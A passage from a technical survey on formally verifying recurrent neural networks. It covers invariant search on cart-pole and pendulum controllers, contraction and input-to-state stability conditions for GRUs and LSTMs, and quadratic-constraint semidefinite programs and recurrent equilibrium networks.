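| Two layers, 16 units each | maximal invariant, step 1 (9.8) | maximal invariant, step 1 (5.3) | maximal invariant, step 1 (9.3) | minimal invariant, step 2 (11.7) |

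Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the two-layer agent keeps the pole balanced indefinitely. A proof for all horizons took less than 12 seconds, which is encouraging.

The table may contain an error, however. A larger ε makes the property easier to satisfy, so a run that exceeds π/10 at step 1 has also exceeded π/40 by then. But the first row lists the violation at step 1 for π/10 and at step 2 for π/40. The third row has a similar contradiction, where the maximal search succeeds for the strictest property but not for the easiest. Reversing the column headings would remove both contradictions.

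It would not explain the second row. The minimal search computes the same sets for every ε and uses ε only to test them. If these sets stop growing at step 3 for one tolerance, the search should return an answer by step 3 for every tolerance.

The maximal invariants at step 1 are also puzzling, because the paper gives the cart's range as −4.8 to 4.8, and a cart standing still at 4.8 cannot be within 1 of the centre a step later. The search must have started from a smaller set, and the proof is valid only if no step can leave that set. The property as printed limits the angle in only one direction, so the pole could fall the other way without violating it. The proofs concern a piecewise linear approximation of the environment, as in the earlier pendulum experiment.

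The second task was to swing a pendulum up from an uncertain position. The property was that its height eventually reaches 1 − ε, where 1 is upright. Hosseini and colleagues tested four values of ε from 0.15 down to 0.01, searching up to 20 steps. Verification took between 32 and 183 seconds for an agent with 10 units, and between 2,156 and 6,903 seconds for one with 20 units. An agent with two layers of 10 units took 8,626 seconds for ε = 0.15 and reached the time limit for the other three values. Bound propagation alone could not settle any of these cases.

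According to Hosseini and colleagues, the 10-unit agent performed worst. A refutation in this task requires a lasso, which is a single run that returns to an earlier state. Because the pendulum can start in many positions, sets of states from different steps can easily overlap even when no single run repeats a state. If the code follows the published pseudocode, some of the refutations may therefore be false.

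## Contraction and Lyapunov functions

k-induction failed on the held value because two runs that start with different values of m stay different forever. Many trained networks gradually forget their starting state instead. If a single step provably brings any two states closer together, a bound for every horizon follows from a short calculation, with no search over sets of states.

### Two consequences of a shrinking step

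A recurrent cell F is a contraction if there are a norm and a number ρ < 1 such that

‖F(h, x) − F(h′, x)‖ ≤ ρ ‖h − h′‖ for all hidden states h and h′ and all x in X

Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, call a recurrent network stable if, for some ρ < 1, each step multiplies the distance between any two hidden states by at most ρ when both receive the same input. If two copies of the network start at h_0 and h_0′ and receive the same inputs, the distance between their states after t steps is therefore at most ρ^t ‖h_0 − h_0′‖.

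The second consequence needs bounded inputs. Choose any state c as a centre, and let D be the largest value of ‖F(c, x) − c‖ over the allowed inputs. Then

‖F(h, x) − c‖ ≤ ‖F(h, x) − F(c, x)‖ + ‖F(c, x) − c‖ ≤ ρ‖h − c‖ + D

Let R = D/(1 − ρ). If h is within R of c, the right-hand side is at most ρR + D = R, so the next state is also within R of c. The ball of radius R around c is therefore an inductive invariant, and if it contains h_0, no run leaves it. The leaky accumulator has ρ = 0.5, and taking c = 0 gives D = 3 and R = 6, which is the exact bound. The accumulator has ρ = 1, and no such ball exists.

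A bound on the state gives a bound on the output. If y_j = V_j h + d_j and h lies in the ball of radius R around c, then y_j is within R‖V_j‖_* of V_j c + d_j, where ‖·‖_* is the dual norm. This holds for every horizon.

The method works well on the network that rotates its state by 45 degrees and scales it by 0.9. Each step shrinks the Euclidean distance between two states by at least a tenth, whether or not the ReLUs are active. If the inputs shift each unit by up to 0.05, then D is 0.05√2 ≈ 0.071 around the centre (10, 10), and R is 0.71. The octagon found earlier gave 0.75, and interval bounds grew without limit. But the ball can be too large to be useful. With ρ = 0.99 and D = 0.5, its radius is 50, although the units of a tanh network always stay within [−1, 1].

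### The matrix test and the choice of norm

ReLU and tanh are 1-Lipschitz, meaning that |f(p) − f(p′)| ≤ |p − p′|. For a plain layer this gives

‖f(Wh + Ux + b) − f(Wh′ + Ux + b)‖ ≤ ‖W(h − h′)‖ ≤ ‖W‖ ‖h − h′‖

where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. A plain layer is therefore a contraction if ‖W‖ < 1. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so for sigmoid layers ‖W‖ < 4 is enough.

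The test depends on the norm. Consider

W = [0.5 2; 0 0.5]

Its Euclidean norm is 2.12, so the test fails. Yet the influence of past states fades quickly, because the second unit halves its value at each step and the first unit receives only this fading signal from it. We can instead measure differences by √(v_1² + 100v_2²), which weights the second coordinate by 10. In this norm, W acts like [0.5 0.2; 0 0.5], whose Euclidean norm is 0.61. The table follows a difference that starts at (0, 1), with both ReLUs active throughout.

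| Steps | Difference | Euclidean length | Weighted length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | (2, 0.5) | 2.06 | 5.39 |
| 2 | (2, 0.25) | 2.02 | 3.20 |
| 4 | (1, 0.063) | 1.00 | 1.18 |
| 8 | (0.125, 0.004) | 0.125 | 0.13 |

The weighted length falls at every step, even though the Euclidean length doubles before it shrinks. Converting the guarantee back to Euclidean distance multiplies it by a constant factor, giving 10 · 0.61^t instead of 0.61^t. A weight of 100 lowers ρ to 0.51 but raises the factor to 100.

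The activation function acts on each coordinate separately and cannot enlarge any |p_i − p_i′|, so it cannot enlarge the distance between two points in a norm that only weights individual coordinates. It can enlarge the distance in a norm that mixes coordinates. For example, in the norm √(100(v_1 − v_2)² + v_2²), the difference between the points (1, 0) and (0, −1) is (1, 1), which has length 1. The ReLU maps these points to (1, 0) and (0, 0), and their difference has length 10.

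Ignoring this can lead to a false proof. The matrix W = [2 4; −1 −2] satisfies W² = 0, so without an activation function every state would vanish in two steps, and some mixed norm makes ‖W‖ arbitrarily small. But with the ReLU and no input, the state (1, 0) doubles at every step. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) allows general norms, but its conditions include an extra diagonal matrix that accounts for the activation function. The next section explains how to search for such matrices.

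*Non-Euclidean Contraction Analysis of Continuous-Time Neural Networks* (Davydov, Proskurnikov and Bullo, 2021) uses linear programming to find the best diagonal weights for norms based on the sum or the maximum of the coordinates. Its networks evolve in continuous time, but for the discrete-time networks here, suitable weights for the maximum norm exist exactly when every eigenvalue of |W| is below 1 in absolute value. The same eigenvalues determine whether interval bounds diverge, so the rotation example fails this test and needs the Euclidean norm.

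### Lyapunov functions and input-to-state stability

Contraction compares two runs, whereas a Lyapunov function L measures the state of one run. In the definition that Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Neural Networks*, use, L(h) lies between two functions of ‖h‖ that increase from zero without limit, and each step satisfies

L(F(h, x)) − L(h) ≤ −a(‖h‖) + b(‖x‖)

where a and b also increase from zero, and a has no upper limit. When the state is large compared with the input, L must fall. A network with such a function is input-to-state stable, or ISS:

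‖h_t‖ ≤ β(‖h_0‖, t) + γ(largest ‖x_s‖ so far)

Here β fades to zero as t grows, and γ increases from zero. Incremental ISS is the corresponding statement about two runs with different inputs:

‖h_t − h_t′‖ ≤ β(‖h_0 − h_0′‖, t) + γ(largest ‖x_s − x_s′‖ so far)

Four cells with one unit separate the three properties.

| New state | ISS | Incremental ISS | Contraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(0.5h + x) | yes | yes | yes, ρ = 0.5 |
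| tanh(h + x) | yes | yes | no |
| x tanh(2h), with x in [0, 1] | yes | no | no |
| ReLU(h + x) | no | no | no |

The third cell is ISS because its state is never larger than its latest input. But if the input is always 1, a run from 0.1 approaches 0.958 and a run from −0.1 approaches −0.958, so the effect of the starting state never fades. In the second cell, two numbers that differ by s before the tanh differ by at most 2 tanh(s/2) after it. This is less than s, so runs under the same inputs converge. However, the ratio of 2 tanh(s/2) to s approaches 1 as s shrinks, so no single ρ below 1 bounds it for all s. With zero input, a run from 1 has only fallen to 0.12 after 100 steps.

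A contraction is always incrementally ISS if a change in the input moves F by at most ℓ times the size of that change. The bound is then

‖h_t − h_t′‖ ≤ ρ^t ‖h_0 − h_0′‖ + ℓ/(1 − ρ) · (largest ‖x_s − x_s′‖ so far)

*Echo State Networks as State-Space Models* (2025) proves this for echo state networks, whose recurrent weights stay fixed while training adjusts the output layer.

For local robustness the incremental bound is more useful than the ball. If an attacker may change every input by ε, the label j of a recorded sequence is safe against label i as long as

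y_j − y_i > ‖V_j − V_i‖_* ℓε/(1 − ρ)

where the left-hand side is the margin on the unchanged sequence. One run of the network and one multiplication decide this, whatever the length. For the leaky accumulator with ε = 0.5, the bound on the change is 1 for all horizons. The exact value after two steps was 0.75.

### A condition for the GRU

Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020), in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, derived conditions for both kinds of stability. The incremental one follows from the GRU's last equation. Assume that all inputs and the starting state lie in [−1, 1], so that every later state does too. Let a and b be two runs with the same inputs, and let δ be the largest difference between them in any hidden unit. For a single unit,

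new difference = (1 − z_a)(h_a − h_b) + z_a(g_a − g_b) + (z_a − z_b)(g_b − h_b)

where z is the update gate and g the candidate. Write ‖·‖ for the largest sum of absolute values in a row of a matrix. The pieces have these bounds:

- |h_a − h_b| ≤ δ, by definition
- |g_a − g_b| ≤ Gδ with G = ‖W_g‖(r̄ + ¼‖W_r‖), because the old state enters the candidate directly and through the reset gate
- |z_a − z_b| ≤ ¼‖W_z‖δ, because the sigmoid's slope is at most ¼
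- |g_b − h_b| ≤ 1 + ḡ

Here r̄ and ḡ are upper bounds on the reset gate and the candidate, and z_min is a lower bound on the update gate. All three come from the row sums of the weights and biases. If G < 1, the worst case is z_a = z_min, and the new difference is at most ρδ with

ρ = 1 − z_min(1 − G) + ¼(1 + ḡ)‖W_z‖

This is below 1 exactly when

G < 1 − (1 + ḡ)‖W_z‖/(4z_min)

which is the published condition in the notation used here. The proof thus establishes contraction in the maximum norm, on the box that the state never leaves. In a GRU with several layers, it is enough that each layer satisfies the condition.

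Suppose one unit has recurrent weights of 0.2 in the update gate, 0.4 in the reset gate and 0.5 in the candidate, and the absolute values of its weights and biases sum to 1 in each gate and 1.5 in the candidate. Then z_min is 0.27, G is 0.42 and ρ is 0.94. If the update gate's recurrent weight rises to 0.4 and its other weights shrink to keep the sum at 1, ρ rises to 1.03 and the test fails.

A failed test does not show that the network is unstable. *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025) criticises the GRU conditions as conservative because they rely on worst-case norms. Each of the four bounds assumes its own worst case, and the four worst cases may never occur together in a single state.

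### Imposing the condition in training

The 2020 GRU paper adds a penalty to the training loss for each layer. The penalty grows with the amount by which the layer violates the inequality, with a safety margin of 0.05. Training stops only when every layer satisfies the inequality and the validation error no longer falls. The final check of the inequality provides the guarantee, since the penalty alone could leave a small violation.

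Bonassi and colleagues tested this on a simulated system of four connected water tanks, using a GRU with three layers of seven units. The constrained network's average fit on test data was 97.05 per cent, compared with 97.21 for an unconstrained one, but training took 640 passes through the data instead of 383. The unconstrained network violated the condition by more than 3,000. The small loss in fit is weak evidence about other tasks, because the tanks appear to be incrementally stable, so a stable model suits them.

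The 2019 LSTM paper uses the Lyapunov function L = |c|_1 + |h|_1, the sum of the absolute values in the memory and the hidden state. With f̄, ī and ō as upper bounds on the three gates, the network is ISS if

(1 + ō)f̄ < 1 and (1 + ō)ī‖W_g‖_1 < 1

where ‖W_g‖_1 is the largest column sum of absolute values. To see why, note that a step leaves at most f̄|c|_1 of the old memory, and that |h_t|_1 is at most ō|c_t|_1, so L counts each remaining unit of memory at most 1 + ō times. Bonassi and colleagues imposed both inequalities as explicit constraints while training an LSTM with five units to model a chemical process, and reported a fit of 98 per cent.

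The first inequality is very restrictive. The paper computes each gate bound as the sigmoid of a non-negative number, so ō is at least 0.5 and f̄ must be below 2/3. Such an LSTM retains less than 2 per cent of a stored value after ten steps. The inequality is not needed for boundedness, since the memory of any LSTM with bounded inputs stays below 1/(1 − f̄). ISS also guarantees that the effect of the starting state fades, and that the state stays small when the inputs and the candidate's bias, which the paper treats as an input, are small.

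Later work relaxes the condition or extends it to other recurrent cells. *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (2025) computes a sequence of successively smaller invariant sets for an LSTM. Smaller sets give tighter bounds on the state, and therefore on the gates, which makes the condition easier to satisfy. *Stability properties of Minimal Gated Unit neural networks* (2026) and *Chaos-Free Networks are Stable Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) apply arguments similar to the GRU proof to two simpler gated architectures.

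### Stable recurrent models and their accuracy

Miller and Hardt asked in 2018 how much accuracy a network loses if training forces it to contract. For plain tanh networks, they reduced any singular value of W above 1 after each update, which keeps ‖W‖ below 1. For LSTMs, they proved that one step is a contraction in the maximum norm if

‖W_i‖, ‖W_o‖ < 1 − f̄, ‖W_g‖ ≤ ¼(1 − f̄) and ‖W_f‖ < (1 − f̄)²

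with row-sum norms throughout. In training they rescaled the rows of the weight matrices and clipped the inputs to keep f̄ below 0.64. At the limits they allowed, the inequalities in their proof give a ρ of about 0.997, so the guaranteed distance takes more than 200 steps to halve. The forget gate alone would halve a stored value in two steps.

The table shows their results on held-out data. Higher is better for slot-filling, which labels the words of a travel query, and lower is better for the rest.

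| Task | Plain, free | Plain, stable | LSTM, free | LSTM, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music (negative log-likelihood) | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Slot-filling (F1 score) | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Words (perplexity) | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Characters (bits per character) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Plain networks lost almost no performance when constrained to be stable. In language modelling, the stable LSTM had 18 per cent higher perplexity on words than the unconstrained one and needed half a bit more per character. This removed more than a third of the LSTM's advantage over plain networks on words and all of it on characters. Miller and Hardt did not retune the other training settings for the stable networks, and they suspect that weaker stability conditions would narrow the gap.

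They also tested the free LSTMs on inputs from the training data, using gradient ascent to search for pairs of hidden states that move apart. The pairs they found moved closer together over about 80 steps for characters and 100 for words. This is evidence that the networks forget in practice, but not a certificate, because the search may have missed the worst pair.

A contraction also has a feed-forward approximation. Let h_t^k be the state obtained by starting from zero k steps ago and reading only the last k inputs. The true run and the truncated one share those inputs, so

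‖h_t − h_t^k‖ ≤ ρ^k ‖h_{t−k}‖ ≤ ρ^k R

where R is the radius of the ball around zero. For the leaky accumulator with k = 10, the error is at most 6/1,024, or about 0.006, at every step of every run. A verifier can therefore analyse an unrolling of fixed length and add this error to its bounds (a later section derives the necessary length from ρ). Miller and Hardt prove a similar result for training: with suitably decreasing step sizes, gradient descent on the truncated model finds nearly the same weights.

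### Networks that must remember

Contracting networks cannot perform some tasks. Suppose a network must report whether its first input was 0 or 1 after reading t further inputs that are the same in both cases. The distance between the two hidden states shrinks to at most ρ^t times its original value. With ρ = 0.9 and t = 100, the output layer would have to magnify the difference nearly 38,000 times to restore it, and any fixed output layer fails once t is large enough. Unbounded counting is also impossible, because the states for different counts must stay at least a fixed distance apart, and a bounded ball has room for only finitely many such states.

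The same problem arises in networks that store patterns. *Dynamical stability for dense patterns in attractor neural networks* (2025) studies models of biological memory in which each stored pattern is a stable fixed point, a state to which nearby states return. Under a constant input, a contraction has exactly one fixed point, so it cannot store several patterns this way. *Associative memory and dead neurons* (2024) gives an example of a ReLU memory that stores only one vector under a global condition on the network's energy, which serves as a Lyapunov function.

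Miller and Hardt accept that their stable models have no long-term memory. They conclude that if a stable and an unstable model do equally well, either the task does not require such memory or the unstable model does not have it. But a network can forget on average without contracting at every step. *The Cost of Long Memory* (2026) notes that selective models, whose inputs control how fast the state decays, can be stable in aggregate even if they are far from contractive on some inputs. Such models fail a test that requires one ρ for all inputs.

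### Certificates for a region

The usual reply is to ask for stability only where the network operates. The following cell stores one bit:

h_t = tanh(2h_{t−1} + x_t)

The cell h′ = tanh(2h + x) isn't a contraction, since its slope with respect to h is 2 when 2h + x = 0. But if the state starts in [0.8, 1] and every input is in [−0.3, 0.3], each new state is at least tanh(1.3) ≈ 0.86, so the state never leaves the region, and the slope there is at most 2(1 − 0.86²) ≈ 0.52. By symmetry, the same holds on [−1, −0.8]. Each region is therefore an invariant on which the cell contracts, and the state keeps its sign for as long as the inputs stay in that range. An input of 4 moves any state in [−1, 1] to at least tanh(2) ≈ 0.96, which writes a positive bit.

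The proof needs both the bound on the slope and the invariance of the region. *A state-space characterization of reliability in FitzHugh-Nagumo neurons and networks* (2025) defines regional contraction so that the distance between two runs is guaranteed to shrink only while both remain in the region. *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) defines incremental ISS on a set that no run can leave. Both papers deal with continuous time.

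For recurrent networks in a control loop, La Bella, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems*, show why a common global test fails. It requires the loop to be stable both when the activation functions act like the identity, as they do near zero, and when their contribution is removed altogether. The second requirement rules out any loop that contains an integrator, a component that adds up its inputs as the accumulator does. A one-dimensional example is

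h_t = 1.2h_{t−1} − 0.8 sat(h_{t−1})

where sat cuts its argument off at −1 and 1. Near zero the state shrinks to 0.4 of its value at each step. From 5 it moves to 5.2, then 5.44, and grows forever, so no global certificate exists. But every run that starts strictly between −4 and 4 returns to zero, and L(h) = h² decreases on that whole interval except at zero itself.

La Bella and colleagues look for an ellipsoid where every run that starts inside stays inside and converges to the resting state. Their conditions cover tanh and similar activation functions, but not external disturbances. *Recurrent neural network-based robust control systems with regional properties* (2025) extends the approach to incremental ISS, on a region or globally.

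Quadratic Lyapunov functions such as h² can certify only ellipsoids, which may fill little of the true safe region. A neural network can represent more flexible Lyapunov functions. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) trains a network with a single hidden layer of tanh units, using a loss designed to enlarge the certified region. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) trains a Lyapunov function together with a controller, then uses branch-and-bound to verify that the function decreases under every allowed disturbance.

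The controllers in the 2026 paper observe the full state of the system and have no memory. With a recurrent controller, the Lyapunov function must depend on the hidden state as well as the environment's state. For the pendulum and its 16-unit network, the verifier would have to cover a region with 18 dimensions instead of two. Splitting every dimension once would then give 262,144 boxes rather than 4.

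## Quadratic constraints and semidefinite programs

Quadratic Lyapunov functions certify only ellipsoids, but a computer can search for them efficiently. The search replaces each activation function with quadratic inequalities that its input and output always satisfy, then looks for a matrix P such that L(h) = hᵀPh decreases on every step that obeys those inequalities. Unlike a linear relaxation, which is valid only on a given input range, these inequalities can hold for every input. The proof therefore needs no prior bounds on the hidden state and covers all horizons at once.

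### Sector and slope constraints

Let p be the input of an activation function f. The graphs of ReLU and tanh lie between two lines through the origin, one with slope 0 and one with slope 1. The **sector constraint** expresses this as

f(p)(p − f(p)) ≥ 0

The **slope constraint** compares two inputs p and p̂. It states that the line through any two points of the graph has a slope between 0 and 1:

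(f(p) − f(p̂)) · ((p − p̂) − (f(p) − f(p̂))) ≥ 0

The two inputs in a slope constraint can belong to different units, to different steps of one run, or to the same unit in two runs. The sigmoid satisfies the slope constraint but not the sector constraint, because its value at zero is 0.5 rather than 0.

### The S-procedure and the matrix inequality

Take a plain layer without inputs or biases, h′ = f(Wh), where h′ is the next hidden state. Each unit i satisfies h′_i((Wh)_i − h′_i) ≥ 0. The goal is to prove L(h′) < L(h) for every h other than zero. The S-procedure multiplies each constraint by a number λ_i ≥ 0, adds the results to the change in L, and requires

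h′ᵀPh′ − hᵀPh + 2 Σ_i λ_i h′_i((Wh)_i − h′_i) < 0 for all (h, h′) ≠ 0

On a real step the sum is non-negative, so the change in L must be negative. The requirement treats h′ as a free vector, which makes it stronger than necessary but easy to check. Its left-hand side is a quadratic form in h and h′, and such a form is negative everywhere except at zero exactly when its matrix is negative definite:

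[−P WᵀΛ; ΛW P − 2Λ] ≺ 0

Here Λ is the diagonal matrix of the λ_i, and ≺ 0 means negative definite. The condition is a linear matrix inequality because the unknowns P and Λ enter it linearly. Finding P and Λ that satisfy it is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that can be solved without branching.

Λ, the extra diagonal matrix from the previous section, makes it safe for P to mix coordinates. That section's unstable ReLU network, with W = [2 4; −1 −2], can't pass the test, because passing would prove stability for every function in the sector, including the ReLU.

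Inputs add further terms. For the leaky accumulator, L(h) = h² and λ = 1 give

h′² − 0.5h² − 2x² + 2h′(0.5h + x − h′) = −(h′ − 0.5h − x)² − (0.5h − x)² ≤ 0

and therefore h′² ≤ 0.5h² + 2x². If h² is at most 36 and x² at most 9, then h′² is at most 18 + 18 = 36. The state never exceeds 6, which is the exact bound.

### A stable network that fails the test

For a single unit, h′ = f(wh), we can set P = 1. The matrix is then negative definite exactly when λ²w² < 2λ − 1. Setting λ = 1 allows the widest range of w, so the test succeeds if and only if |w| < 1.

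It has to fail when |w| ≥ 1. The identity function f(p) = p satisfies both the sector and slope constraints, and it gives h′ = wh, which does not approach zero for these weights.

The network h′ = ReLU(−2h) fails the test because |w| = 2, even though every run reaches zero within two steps. A positive state moves to 0 in one step, and a negative state such as −1 moves to 2 and then to 0.

The proof needs the fact that ReLU outputs are never negative. From the first step on, h and h′ are both ReLU outputs, so hh′ ≥ 0. Adding this constraint with a multiplier 2μ gives

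h′² − h² + 2λh′(−2h − h′) + 2μhh′

With λ = 1 and μ = 2 the mixed terms cancel, leaving −h² − h′², so L decreases until the state is zero. The same argument works for every negative w with μ = −w. With the added constraint, the test succeeds if and only if w < 1, the same condition under which ReLU(wh) approaches zero from every starting state.

No quadratic constraint on a single input-output pair could have achieved this, because a quadratic form has the same value at (p, y) and (−p, −y). The identity and the ReLU agree for positive p. For negative p, the identity's point (p, p) is the negative of (−p, −p), which lies on the ReLU's graph. Any quadratic inequality that holds for one ReLU therefore also holds for the identity, and only a constraint that links several ReLUs or several steps can separate them.

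### Constraints summed over time

An **integral quadratic constraint** needs to hold only when summed over time. Let r_t collect the inputs and outputs of the activation functions at step t and the N steps before it, with zeros for anything before the start. The constraint is

Σ_{t=0,…,T} r_tᵀ M r_t ≥ 0 for every T

where M is a fixed symmetric matrix. Individual terms may be negative. For example, let y_t = tanh(p_t) and g_t = p_t − y_t. The sum of g_t(y_t − y_{t−1}) is never negative. For the inputs 2 and 1, the two terms are 0.999 and −0.048.

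Because g increases with y, the area G(y) under its graph from 0 to y is convex, which gives g_t(y_t − y_{t−1}) ≥ G(y_t) − G(y_{t−1}). Summing this inequality over the steps leaves G(y_T) on the right, which is at least 0. The resulting constraint is a simple member of the Zames–Falb family, the standard integral constraints for functions with restricted slope.

The Lyapunov argument changes little. Suppose the matrix inequality gives

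L_{t+1} − L_t + ε‖h_t‖² + r_tᵀ M r_t ≤ 0

for some ε > 0, where L may also depend on the stored inputs and outputs. Summing from 0 to T and dropping the non-negative terms L_{T+1} and Σ r_tᵀ M r_t gives ε Σ‖h_t‖² ≤ L_0 for every T. The states must therefore approach zero. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, call such constraints "hard". "Soft" constraints hold only in the limit of infinite T, and the argument above would not work with them because it stops the sum at an arbitrary step.

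### Constraints specific to ReLU

Three conditions describe y = ReLU(p) completely: y ≥ 0, y ≥ p and y(y − p) = 0. The first two are linear, so they don't fit directly into a quadratic test. Ebihara, Waki and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks by IQC with Copositive Mutipliers*, fit them in by stacking the non-negative numbers y_i − p_i and y_i of all units into a vector z and using

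zᵀQz ≥ 0

where Q is any copositive matrix, meaning that the inequality holds for all z without negative entries. Products such as y_i y_j ≥ 0 are special cases. Deciding whether a matrix is copositive is itself a hard problem (co-NP-complete), so Ebihara and colleagues restrict Q to sums of a positive semidefinite matrix and a matrix without negative entries. This loses nothing up to size 4, which corresponds to two ReLUs, but may exclude useful matrices beyond that.

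In an experiment that varied two weights of a network with six ReLUs, adding copositive constraints to the older ones, including static Zames–Falb constraints, certified more combinations of the two weights. A simpler test that used only non-negative outputs and a bound on the network's gain certified fewer combinations than the older constraints, but it certified at least one that they did not.

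Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, describe every quadratic constraint that n ReLUs satisfy at one step. A constraint is in this set if and only if 2^n matrices derived from it, one for each pattern of input signs, are all copositive. They prove that only two functions satisfy the whole set, the ReLU and its mirror image −ReLU(−p). By the identity argument above, this result requires at least two units. The mirror image does no harm in a network without biases, because replacing ReLU with it and negating the inputs only reverses the sign of every run.

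An earlier paper by the same group, *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024), combines ReLU constraints across several steps. Its main benchmark amounts to the recursion

p_t = 0.5p_{t−1} − α(2y_{t−1} + 0.92y_{t−2}), y_t = f(p_t)

and the task is to find the largest α for which a test proves stability. The 2025 paper compares four tests on this benchmark. "Block" tests compare the Lyapunov function at states N steps apart, with constraints linking the steps in between. "Summed" tests use integral constraints. A larger N links more steps.

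| Constraints | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope, block | 0.652 | 0.652 | 0.807 | 0.848 |
| Slope, summed | 0.650 | 0.909 | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| ReLU, block | 0.652 | 0.652 | 1.173 | 2.216 |
| ReLU, summed | 0.650 | 1.455 | 169.7 | 221.2 |

No test based on slope alone can exceed 1.087, because the recursion becomes unstable at that value when f is the identity. The ReLU tests far exceed this limit. The block test reached 181.5 in the 2024 paper, but only with N = 12.

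The network is stable for every α ≥ 0, so even 221 is not its limit. Since y is never negative, p_t is at most 0.5p_{t−1}, so y_t is at most half of y_{t−1}. The outputs therefore converge to zero, and so does p. As with ReLU(−2h), the feedback can only lower the ReLU's input. The figures measure how much each test can prove about this network, which is less than this elementary argument proves.

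The same programs can bound a network's gain, the smallest γ such that ‖output‖ ≤ γ‖input‖ for every input, where each norm is the square root of the sum of squares over all steps. *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends the summed constraints from one ReLU to several and proves that linking more steps never worsens the best bound. On a network with two ReLUs, the bound fell from 4.017 without links between steps to 1.136 with links to three past steps. Constraints based on slope alone gave 14.22 and 1.698. A single pulse of size 1 on this network's first input produces an output of 1 at the same step, so the true gain is at least 1 and the bound of 1.136 is at most 14 per cent too high.

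A gain bound limits the state less tightly the longer the input continues. The leaky accumulator has a gain of 2. After T inputs of 3, the input norm is 3√T, so the gain only guarantees a state of at most 6√T, which is 60 at step 100. The earlier inequality h′² ≤ 0.5h² + 2x² gave a bound of 6 on the state at every step.

### Recurrent equilibrium networks

Stability without inputs does not imply contraction. The network h′ = ReLU(−2h + x) is stable without input, but with the constant input 15 it stays at 5 when started there, while from 5.1 it moves away until it alternates between 0 and 15. The constraint hh′ ≥ 0 has no counterpart for the difference between two runs, because two ReLU outputs can change in opposite directions. Contraction proofs therefore rely mainly on the slope constraint. The 2024 paper on complete sets also describes all valid constraints on differences, but these involve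 4^n copositivity conditions.

One can also make the network contract from the outset rather than test it after training. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, proposed a network of the form

v_t = f(Dv_t + C h_{t−1} + U x_t + b_v)
h_t = A h_{t−1} + B v_t + G x_t + b_h

The vector v_t appears on both sides of the first equation, so computing it requires solving this equation at every step. If D has non-zero entries only below its diagonal, each unit depends only on the units before it, and the equation describes an ordinary feed-forward network with several layers. For other matrices D, there may be no solution or more than one. For example, with a single ReLU, v = ReLU(2v − 1) has the solutions 0 and 1, and v = ReLU(2v + 1) has none.

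The tutorial *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) gives the matrix inequality for contraction. In the notation used here, it is

[E + Eᵀ − P −F −B̃; −Fᵀ P −C̃ᵀ; −B̃ᵀ −C̃ 2Λ − ΛD − DᵀΛ] ≻ 0

where A = E⁻¹F, B = E⁻¹B̃ and C = Λ⁻¹C̃. Multiplying this matrix from both sides by the differences between two runs in h_t, h_{t−1} and v_t gives

ΔhᵀPΔh at the new step < ΔhᵀPΔh at the old step − 2ΔvᵀΛ(Δp − Δv)

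where Δp is the difference in the inputs of f. The slope constraint makes the last product non-negative, so the distance shrinks. The lower right block also guarantees that the equation for v_t has exactly one solution.

The inequality holds by construction if the large matrix is set equal to XᵀX + εI, which is positive definite for any matrix X and any small ε > 0. This determines P, F, B̃ and C̃ directly, and E and D up to a few free parameters. Training can then adjust X by ordinary gradient descent, without a penalty or a final check. For a plain layer with a single unit, writing the weight as w = θ/√(1 + θ²) does the same, since every real θ gives |w| < 1.

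Training under this matrix inequality can only reach contracting networks, which fit the data worse on tasks that need lasting memory but may lose little on others. Miller and Hardt's measurements of this loss are only a rough guide here, because they imposed cruder conditions than the inequality. For linear systems, the inequality allows every stable matrix A, even those whose norm is above 1. Setting B̃ and C̃ to zero, E = P and F = PA leaves the condition P − AᵀPA ≻ 0, and for every stable A, some P satisfies it.

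### A Lipschitz certificate for a fixed number of steps

Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, note that the guarantees for recurrent equilibrium networks leave out errors in the starting state. These errors matter for controllers that restart their model often. They therefore unroll a plain network for N steps and look for the smallest K such that

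‖Δy_N‖ ≤ K ‖(Δx_1, …, Δx_N, Δh_0)‖

for any two runs. Their method, RNN-SDP, minimises ρ = K² subject to

‖Δy_N‖² − ρ(Σ_t ‖Δx_t‖² + ‖Δh_0‖²) + 2 Σ_{t,i} τ_{t,i} Δh_{t,i}(Δp_{t,i} − Δh_{t,i}) ≤ 0

for all vectors of differences. The multipliers τ_{t,i} ≥ 0 belong to the slope constraints, one for each unit at each step. This is the S-procedure again, with the unrolled network in place of a Lyapunov function. The result covers only the output at step N, so a guarantee for all outputs up to that step requires N separate programs.

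Hamelbeck and Schiffer trained 100 tanh networks to predict the water levels in three connected tanks, and kept the norm of W below 1. They computed K for sequence lengths from 1 to 100 and compared it with the largest ratio gradient ascent found, which is a lower bound on the true constant. At length 1 the certified value was less than 1 per cent above this lower bound. For long sequences the gap settled at about 30 per cent. Using known limits on the inputs to narrow the range of slopes of tanh reduced the certified values by only 1.1 per cent on average.

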